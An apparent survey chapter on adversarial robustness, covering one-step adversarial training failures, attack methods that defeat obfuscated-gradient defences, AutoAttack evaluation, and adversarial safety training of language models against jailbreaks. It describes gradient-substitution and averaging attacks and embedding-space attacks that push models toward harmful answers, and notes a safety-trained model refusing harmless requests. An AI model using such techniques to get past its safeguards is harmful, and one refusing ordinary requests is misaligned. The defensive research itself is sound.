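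Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) explained the collapse by a loss of local linearity. When the loss bends within the budget, gradients at neighbouring points disagree and the single step goes astray. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at two nearby points diverge:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η is a random perturbation. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating a quantity that already contains gradients, which takes a lot of computation. In Pan and Yao's tests, GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

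De Jorge and colleagues (2022) proposed N-FGSM, which draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and leaves out the clipping. In FGSM-RS with a step of ε, a pixel that starts at −ε/2 ends at ε/2, and one that starts at ε/2 gets clipped at ε. The total change to a pixel averages only 0.75ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the network trains on weaker perturbations than the budget allows. In N-FGSM with noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the total change ranges from −ε to 3ε along that direction and averages ε. Some training perturbations therefore exceed the budget the network is supposed to withstand, but the perturbations vary much more than in FGSM-RS.

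### Perturbations that lower the loss

After a collapse, some FGSM perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. *SORA* describes these "abnormal adversarial examples" as a sign that the network has adapted to perturbations of one size. In its tests on a collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply with an FGSM step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" and presents it as overlooked, although Kurakin and colleagues had already varied ε in 2016 to avoid the same problem.

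*SORA* proposes an attack whose step size adapts to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the randomly shifted image, p its sign and g′ the gradient after the step. The quantity

v = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start, both measured along p. If the slope falls at a constant rate over a step of length α_0, it reaches zero at

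α* = α_0 / (1 − v)

For the one-pixel loss d − 5d² from the discussion of BIM, the slope is 1 at the start and 0.5 after a step of 0.05. The formula gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, where the loss peaks. The method averages v over recent batches, caps α* at a maximum, and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. It needs almost no extra computation, because training already backpropagates the loss on the perturbed image and only has to continue through one more layer to get g′.

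Comparing g and g′ also gives early warning that one-step training is failing. In a plain FGSM run, the cosine between them began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to training images so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They argue that a collapsed network has two pathways, one that responds to the image and another that responds to the FGSM perturbation, and that the perturbations for each class share a pattern that acts as the trigger for that class. This extends the idea of label leaking from single images to whole classes.

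One test of this idea added a term to the FGSM-RS training objective that favors perturbations that differ from the running average for their class. With this term, the network in the 16/255 experiment did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, a standard way to remove a backdoor, helped at first, but the collapse soon returned.

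Another part of their evidence fits the trigger account less well. They found that the perturbations of different classes were clearly separate before the collapse and completely overlapped after it, which they take as a sign that the second pathway dominates the gradient. But if the perturbations carried a pattern that identified the class, we would expect them to be easier to tell apart after the collapse. The comparison may miss a faint pattern beneath larger variations, but then it doesn't support the trigger account either.

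### Weights that drift

Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches, the current ones and a running average of earlier ones. Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged weights stayed robust. The current weights' accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

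Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM images along the way. For checkpoints after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along the line, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

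The averaged weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Each batch moves the average only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, or about 5% over 100 batches, so it could hardly have changed during the collapse. The longer runs are better evidence, and in 7 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights never collapsed.

His remedy is to replace the weights with their average whenever accuracy under PGD on a set of validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. He combined this reset with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together. On CIFAR-10 the combination reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, and none of its four runs collapsed. But the reset took effect in only one of them. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.94%. On two other datasets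 the reset never took effect, so the good results there come from the training loss. The reset also fails to rescue plain FGSM training, where he had measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts too.

### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers disagree about whether training favours the collapse. Zhao and colleagues argue that a network learns to recognise the trigger because doing so lowers the loss, and the high accuracy of collapsed networks on FGSM images supports this view. Pan argues that the collapse does not improve the training loss and that the weights merely drift.

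His measurement doesn't settle this, because he compared the collapsed weights with an average. Averaged weights usually have a lower loss than individual ones, so the collapsed weights could still have a lower loss than those just before them. His percentages may also make changes look small. His training setup uses label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 for the correct class with 0.64 and spreads the rest over the other classes. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.44. If he measured the smoothed loss, a 7.5% change from 2.0 would be more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

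Tramèr and colleagues show that a network with masked gradients can have a low one-step loss, but not how training produces such a network, so their argument is compatible with either side. The weight gradient treats the perturbation as fixed, so no single update is computed to weaken the attack, but the network could still drift toward masked gradients over many updates.

Loss of linearity is consistent with both explanations and seems to come first, since Pan found that the FGSM and PGD directions drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. A remedy's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because if the collapse needs several things to happen in turn, preventing any one of them will stop it.

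### The 2026 comparison of fast methods

Pan and Yao trained the same networks on the same data with more than twenty methods, running each method three times for 100 epochs. The table lists some of these methods, with their average accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 and their training time on CIFAR-10. The networks are small and were trained without extra data, so the accuracies are well below the best that larger networks achieve.

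| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 |
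| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 |

NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, LIET removes label information during training, FGSM-PGI starts each attack from earlier perturbations, and FGSM-RS-CS smooths training. LIET did best overall among the one-step methods, but Pan and Yao co-authored it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

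They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. "Match" is fair, but "surpass" depends largely on which PGD result is used for comparison. They state that every method used weight averaging, yet they list PGD results with and without it, and the two differ by six points on CIFAR-10. Compared with PGD with averaging, the one-step methods fall slightly short on both CIFAR datasets, and LIET's 0.11-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs.

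The table also doesn't show most collapses, because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images. When Pan repeated plain FGSM training under the same protocol, it collapsed around the twentieth epoch, so its 37.28% probably comes from a version saved before the collapse.

Even this safeguard can fail. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give about those figures. Under ten-step PGD, the test used to select the networks, ELLE averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so no run can have scored below 46%, including the one that AutoAttack defeated almost completely.

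## Testing whether a model is robust

The ELLE networks all did well under ten-step PGD, yet AutoAttack defeated one of them almost completely. This can happen because finding a misclassified image within the perturbation budget proves that an error exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule out errors that another attack could find. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget.

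A better attack can lower this bound considerably. K-winners-take-all is a defence in which each layer passes on only its largest values. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Croce and Hein lowered the figure to 18.50% with AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, now lists 7.40%, after one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

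### Bounds from the other side

Verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier calculates how low the correct class's logit could go, and how high each of the others could go, over all the perturbations in the budget. If the correct class's lowest logit is still above the highest of the others, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. Suppose a pixel can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, two hidden units both copy it, and the margin is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, since the units are always equal. A verifier that tracks each unit separately has to allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6, so it puts the lowest possible margin at −0.1 and can't certify the image. The share of images it certifies is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

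Both bounds exist for a few networks that their designers trained to be easy to verify:

| Network | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, budget 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The upper and lower bounds on the MNIST network's robust accuracy are 0.64 percentage points apart, or 64 of the 10,000 test digits. Before AutoAttack the gap was about three points, because the network's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. On CIFAR-10 only 40 images remain undecided, but making robustness provable greatly reduced the network's accuracy. It classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, hardly more than the 44.04% that the network from Mądry and colleagues gets right under AutoAttack. For most networks testers have only the upper bound, so they need to know when it is likely to be far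 too high.

### Defences that mislead the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to work against white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that their design made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The paper sorts the causes of obfuscated gradients into three groups. They report breaking six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

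The first is a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the brightness exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes the row, so the derivative is nearly always zero. Its designers took the linear explanation of adversarial examples seriously and wanted to make the network less linear.

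The second is randomness. One defence resizes every image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. The gradient an attacker computes for one random draw may be wrong for the next.

The third is a long chain of computation. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to clean an image in many passes before it reaches the classifier. If each of 150 passes halves the derivative, the result is too small for single precision and rounds to zero. The derivative explodes if each pass doubles it.

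### Substitute and averaged gradients

The repair for a step without a useful derivative is to run the real step forwards and pretend it was a smoother one when backpropagating. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and so does one at 0.43, so FGSM sees a derivative of zero and leaves the pixel alone. But rounding changes a pixel very little, so the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing and had a derivative of 1. The attack then works like this:

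1. Round the current image and compute the classifier's input gradient at the rounded version.
2. Apply the sign step to the image as it was before rounding.
3. Repeat.

After a few steps of 0.01, the pixel passes 0.45 and the classifier receives 0.5. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them than usual. For thermometer encoding, the substitute for each one or zero is the amount by which the pixel exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Athalye and colleagues write that rounding this amount down gives back the encoding, but it has to be rounded up. They also found that the forward pass has to keep the real preprocessing step, because attacks that used the substitute in both directions worked far less well or not at all.

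Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws t:

∇(average of f(t(x))) = average of ∇f(t(x))

If a pixel's derivative is 3, −1, 2 and −2 in four draws, a single draw has an even chance of giving the wrong sign, but the average is 0.5, so the attack brightens the pixel. The same procedure makes perturbations transfer better, and attackers use random resizing for that purpose too.

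A change of variables can deal with long chains. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves alone, and searches over z without ever differentiating through the loop. In practice Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend with a substitute gradient. These are some of their results:

| Defence | Test set | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the repair |
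|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Athalye and colleagues' description of six defences as "completely" broken applies to each one without adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, but this is worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained against a weak attack. One of the six was a detector of adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defence. Athalye and colleagues didn't need a repaired gradient to defeat it, because it missed high-confidence examples made without any knowledge of the detector. Defense-GAN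 was only partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time on MNIST.

Both defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the level claimed for it, and the network from Mądry and colleagues was still 47% accurate under attack.

### Warning signs

An attack that fails because of a bad gradient often leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues list five:

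- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack has more chances to correct its direction, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Knowing the weights can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker is free to ignore them. Adversarial examples made on another network cut the thermometer-encoded, adversarially trained network to 67% when the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
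- **Random search finds errors that gradients miss.** The suggested test is to draw 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy.** With no limit, the attacker can swap in a picture of something else.
- **A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.**

The fourth sign can be checked without an unlimited budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single answer, which is right for one class at most. With ten equally common classes, accuracy under a perfect attack can't exceed 10%, so a higher figure means the attack is failing.

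Interpreting these signs takes judgement. Square Attack beats Auto-PGD on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, but only by two points, and nobody has broken that network. The fifth sign can come from using a weak attack on an undefended network, as it did when Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM on ImageNet. A network that shows none of the signs can still be vulnerable to an attack no one has tried.

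*Auto-ART* (2026) tries to automate the checks. Its software checks for masking before the main test, partly by comparing white-box with black-box attacks and using a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. Whether the difference exceeds a fixed threshold depends on the attacks used. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD by 20 percentage points with the cross-entropy loss but by only 12 with the logits-ratio loss, so only the first difference would exceed a threshold of 15 points.

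### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines sometimes got the answer wrong, because every new defence called for new settings. Their alternative, AutoAttack, has no settings to choose. It runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the logits-ratio loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes that the network ranks highest for the original image.
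3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The networks below, all for CIFAR-10, show why Croce and Hein mixed the attacks:

| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
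|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network from Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |

On the first network, the cross-entropy attack barely lowered accuracy, while the logits-ratio attack reduced it to zero. Square Attack did badly on the second network but best on the third, where FAB found no errors. On the last network, the four attacks together lowered accuracy more than any one of them, because different attacks succeeded on different images. The logits-ratio attack was the most reliable. Across all the networks, it never left accuracy more than 12 percentage points higher than the best single attack did, compared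 with as much as 89 points for cross-entropy.

Targeting specific classes also made attacks much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted logits-ratio attack with five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the version with nine target classes reduced it to 35.93%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had claimed. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had required 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. For networks with random components, they averaged 20 gradients at every step, and the measured accuracy was more than 10 points below the claim in seven of nine cases. Several defences with record claims were weaker than the 2017 network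 from Mądry and colleagues. One of them, adversarial interpolation training, had a claimed robust accuracy of 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

Results from a fixed attack are easy to compare across papers, but a defence can interfere with the attack, deliberately or not. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, it needs a new attack. RobustBench describes adaptive tests as valuable but too slow and impossible to standardise. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, restricts which networks it accepts, and adds results from stronger attacks as people submit them.

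Some of those later results are large. In each row below, someone added a component to an existing robust network:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

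MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, all three additions appeared to improve robustness by one to almost five points. Against adapted attacks, all three modified networks did worse than the originals. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient, the repair from 2018. The stronger attack on the neural ODE block combined AutoAttack with perturbations transferred from the original network.

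Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and so still calls the first of these the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 75.28%. Other papers weaken the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as ineffective on its networks and uses a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's, which is a small error for adversarially trained networks. But FAB was the strongest single attack on the bilaterally trained network above, and a tester can't know in advance which attack a new defence will fail against.

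Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert, and researchers have tried to automate the work with large language models (LLMs). Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built an LLM agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger LLM broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on real defences. Today's success rates are probably higher, because LLMs have become much better at programming since March 2025, when these results were reported.

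### The records

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 8/255. The same network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a fairer baseline for comparison. On the RobustBench leaderboard of April 2026, the highest accuracy that had held up against every known attack was 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). That network is much larger but of the same general type, and its training used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

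The best network on the leaderboard with the same architecture as the 2017 one, and no additional images, reaches 58.04%. Better training methods therefore account for roughly half of the 30-point gain, and larger networks and more data account for the rest.

In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported a slightly higher 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% on unaltered images. Their network isn't on the April leaderboard, so the figure is their own. They trained a vision transformer with TRADES on a mixture of real images and 50 million synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. In a shorter test with a smaller transformer, they varied the share of synthetic images:

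| Share of synthetic images | No attack | Under PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The synthetic images added 17 points, far more than a larger network or longer training did. Under AutoAttack, the larger transformer scored less than a point higher than the smaller one, and training the larger one for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added almost three points. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the longest run would have taken about 43 hours at the reported speed on a TPU v4-256, a section of one of Google's machine-learning supercomputers.

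In 2016, multi-step training on ImageNet gave Kurakin and colleagues no robustness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the record at the time. Their network has a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier one, and they trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD by two points.

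Robust networks still make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate for 41 CIFAR-10 networks and 8.5 points less accurate for 30 ImageNet networks.

### Objections to small max-norm budgets

All these records are for attacks that change no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, or 4 on ImageNet. Few real attackers have a reason to stay within that limit. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs the picture to remain usable, but can crop it, tilt it, add a border or cover part of it with text. Most of these changes exceed the limit many times over. Athalye and colleagues advise against threat models with unrealistic restrictions, but they mean limits on the attacker's knowledge and computing power.

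The measure is usually defended as a minimum test. A person can see that a change of 8 levels hasn't turned a cat into a dog, so an error within that limit is clearly the network's fault. An attacker with more freedom can still use every perturbation within the limit, so the network's accuracy against that attacker is also at most 73.71%. The measure can therefore be used to refute a claim of security but not to support one.

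The evidence is mixed on whether robustness within the budget carries over to other changes. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on max-norm perturbations gives limited protection under other norms. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on max-norm perturbations, and it beat earlier networks trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks. So some robustness carries over, at least to other small perturbations. *Auto-ART* recommends testing several norms, because testing only one can miss a network's worst failures.

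A separate criticism is that a network can keep its answers steady within the budget without seeing images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues this based on a study of ImageNet networks trained at 4/255, including 17 from the upper part of the RobustBench ranking. RobustBench justifies the focus on norms on the grounds that they are the best-studied case and that robust networks have other uses, such as transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained network to a new task.

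## Text models and models that read images and text

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so an attack can lower the likelihood of the single correct class. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most questions have several acceptable answers. Researchers therefore choose a reference answer, such as one that a person wrote, and use the likelihood of that answer instead of the likelihood of a correct class.

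### The likelihood of a reference answer

Writing a token is a classification problem in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. For an input x and a reference answer y of T tokens, the likelihood of the answer is the product

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss on the answer is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on its tokens. If a model describing a photograph gives the four tokens of the reference caption "A dog on grass" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the caption's likelihood is their product, 0.324, and its loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.13.

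An attack can raise this sum by making an unimportant token less likely. If the probability of "A" falls from 0.9 to 0.009 because the model now begins with "The", the loss rises by 4.6, but the model still describes a dog on grass.

A paraphrase can also replace the whole answer. Suppose the question is what a man is riding, the reference answer is "bicycle", and the attacker can reach either of two outputs:

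| Output | bicycle | bike | horse | Loss on "bicycle" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | bicycle (right) |
| First perturbation | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.30 | bike (right) |
| Second perturbation | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.05 | horse (wrong) |

An attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first perturbation and fails. A high enough loss guarantees that a classifier makes an error, but a model that answers in text could give "bicycle" a probability of zero and still answer "bike".

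In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues dealt with this in two ways when they attacked models that answer questions about images. Each question came with ten human answers, and they attacked the five most frequent in turn. They then ran targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and "Word", which are wrong answers to almost any question. A targeted attack avoids the paraphrase problem because once a wrong answer has a probability above 1/2, no correct wording can be more likely.

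### From words to embeddings

The sign step needs inputs that can change by small amounts, but words are discrete. A text model represents a word as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 in that word's entry and 0 in all the others. Swapping one word for another changes two entries by 1, so the smallest possible change has a max norm of 1. An FGSM step of 0.1 would produce a list that doesn't represent any word.

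However, the model first looks up an embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the word. The loss has a gradient with respect to this vector, so an attacker who can change the model's internal values can perturb it like the pixels of an image.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, were the first to use adversarial training on a text model, as far as they knew. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector and moved it by ε · g / ‖g‖₂, the L2 version of FGSM. Training could have made the embeddings so large that a perturbation of length ε had almost no effect, so they normalized the embeddings to mean zero and variance one.

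They tested the method on IMDB film reviews, which the network had to label as positive or negative. The virtual adversarial version, which needs no labels, also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews:

| Perturbation during training | Reviews used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labelled | 7.39% |
| Random | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | Labelled | 6.21% |
| Random | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
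| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

The training also changed the embeddings. In the ordinary network, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was only the 19th nearest. However, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of much shorter reviews, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

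These error rates are for ordinary reviews. Miyato and colleagues said they were not offering the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce it.

### Safety training with embedding perturbations

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often find prompts that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training could help, but it requires searching through combinations of tokens for such prompts, and repeating the search as the weights change. R2D2, a method from early 2024, runs this search during training.

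Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of a harmful request:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(harmful answer | x + δ))

This is a targeted attack, since it raises the likelihood of a particular unwanted answer. The training method, CAT, then adjusts the weights to minimise

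−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Without the last term, a model can learn to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, drops that term and instead compares the model with its original version. Let h be the log-likelihood of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer, less the same difference for the original model on the unperturbed prompt. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant, so training stops increasing h once it reaches 1/(2β).

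The budget limits each embedding's movement, measured in the L2 norm, to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. (The plain gradient would suit an L2 budget more naturally than its signs.) Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.4 lengths apart, at least 14 times this budget. Swapping one word for another will therefore usually change an embedding much more than any perturbation in training did, although the attack can perturb every token at once. Experiments are needed to test whether robustness to these perturbations also protects against attacks that use real text.

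Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests and three automated text attacks. One attack succeeded 40% of the time on a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time on a version trained with CAT. The small model Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks after CAPO training, though with only 40 requests, an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. CAT was less reliable, and one attack still often succeeded on two of the models. Running CAPO without perturbations did not make the Gemma model more robust, so the perturbations matter.

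They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, and suggest that the first could stand in for the second. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models.

### The cost, and what the models lose

Computing one perturbation took 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 search. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO, largely because it processed 22 times as many examples. R2D2 reuses its attacks for several steps, so by the published totals it used about 324 passes per training example, roughly 13 times CAPO's 24.

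Making a model robust can make it less useful in ways that standard tests miss. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, doesn't reveal this problem because testers usually run it without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands to check for it and found that their own models refused far fewer of them than R2D2 did.

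### Perturbing the hidden states

An embedding is the first of many vectors that a language model computes for each token. Latent adversarial training perturbs the later ones too. The version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) is untargeted, so it lowers the likelihood of the desired output, as FGSM does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack targeted in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They ran PGD on the hidden states at four layers, with a separate L2 budget for each layer, to make a harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. They perturbed only the prompt positions.

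The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs for the trained versions. The last two columns cover six tests, one of which simply asks the harmful question:

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
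| Refusal training with embedding and hidden-state perturbations | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement. The perturbations then cut the remaining attack success rate by about two thirds, but lower the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true success rates may be lower, because the automated grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues could still find prompts by hand that got past the trained model.

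On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, because the number of passes does not account for how many a GPU can run in parallel.

They also compared targeted with untargeted perturbations, and the untargeted ones worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. The paraphrase problem may explain this. A perturbation can make "Sorry, I can't do that" less likely by making some other refusal more likely, and training on it then teaches the model little about harmful answers.

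Other researchers have since adopted and extended these methods. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, with 16 PGD steps on the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies hidden-state perturbations to a different problem, that a model's answer depends on how the user words the question. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT adds some word-level attacks to the embedding perturbations and takes about as long to run as CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt to try to explain why robustness to embedding attacks carries over to word-level attacks.

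### PGD on models that read images

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text. Its image input consists of pixels, so FGSM and PGD can perturb the input directly instead of perturbing embeddings.

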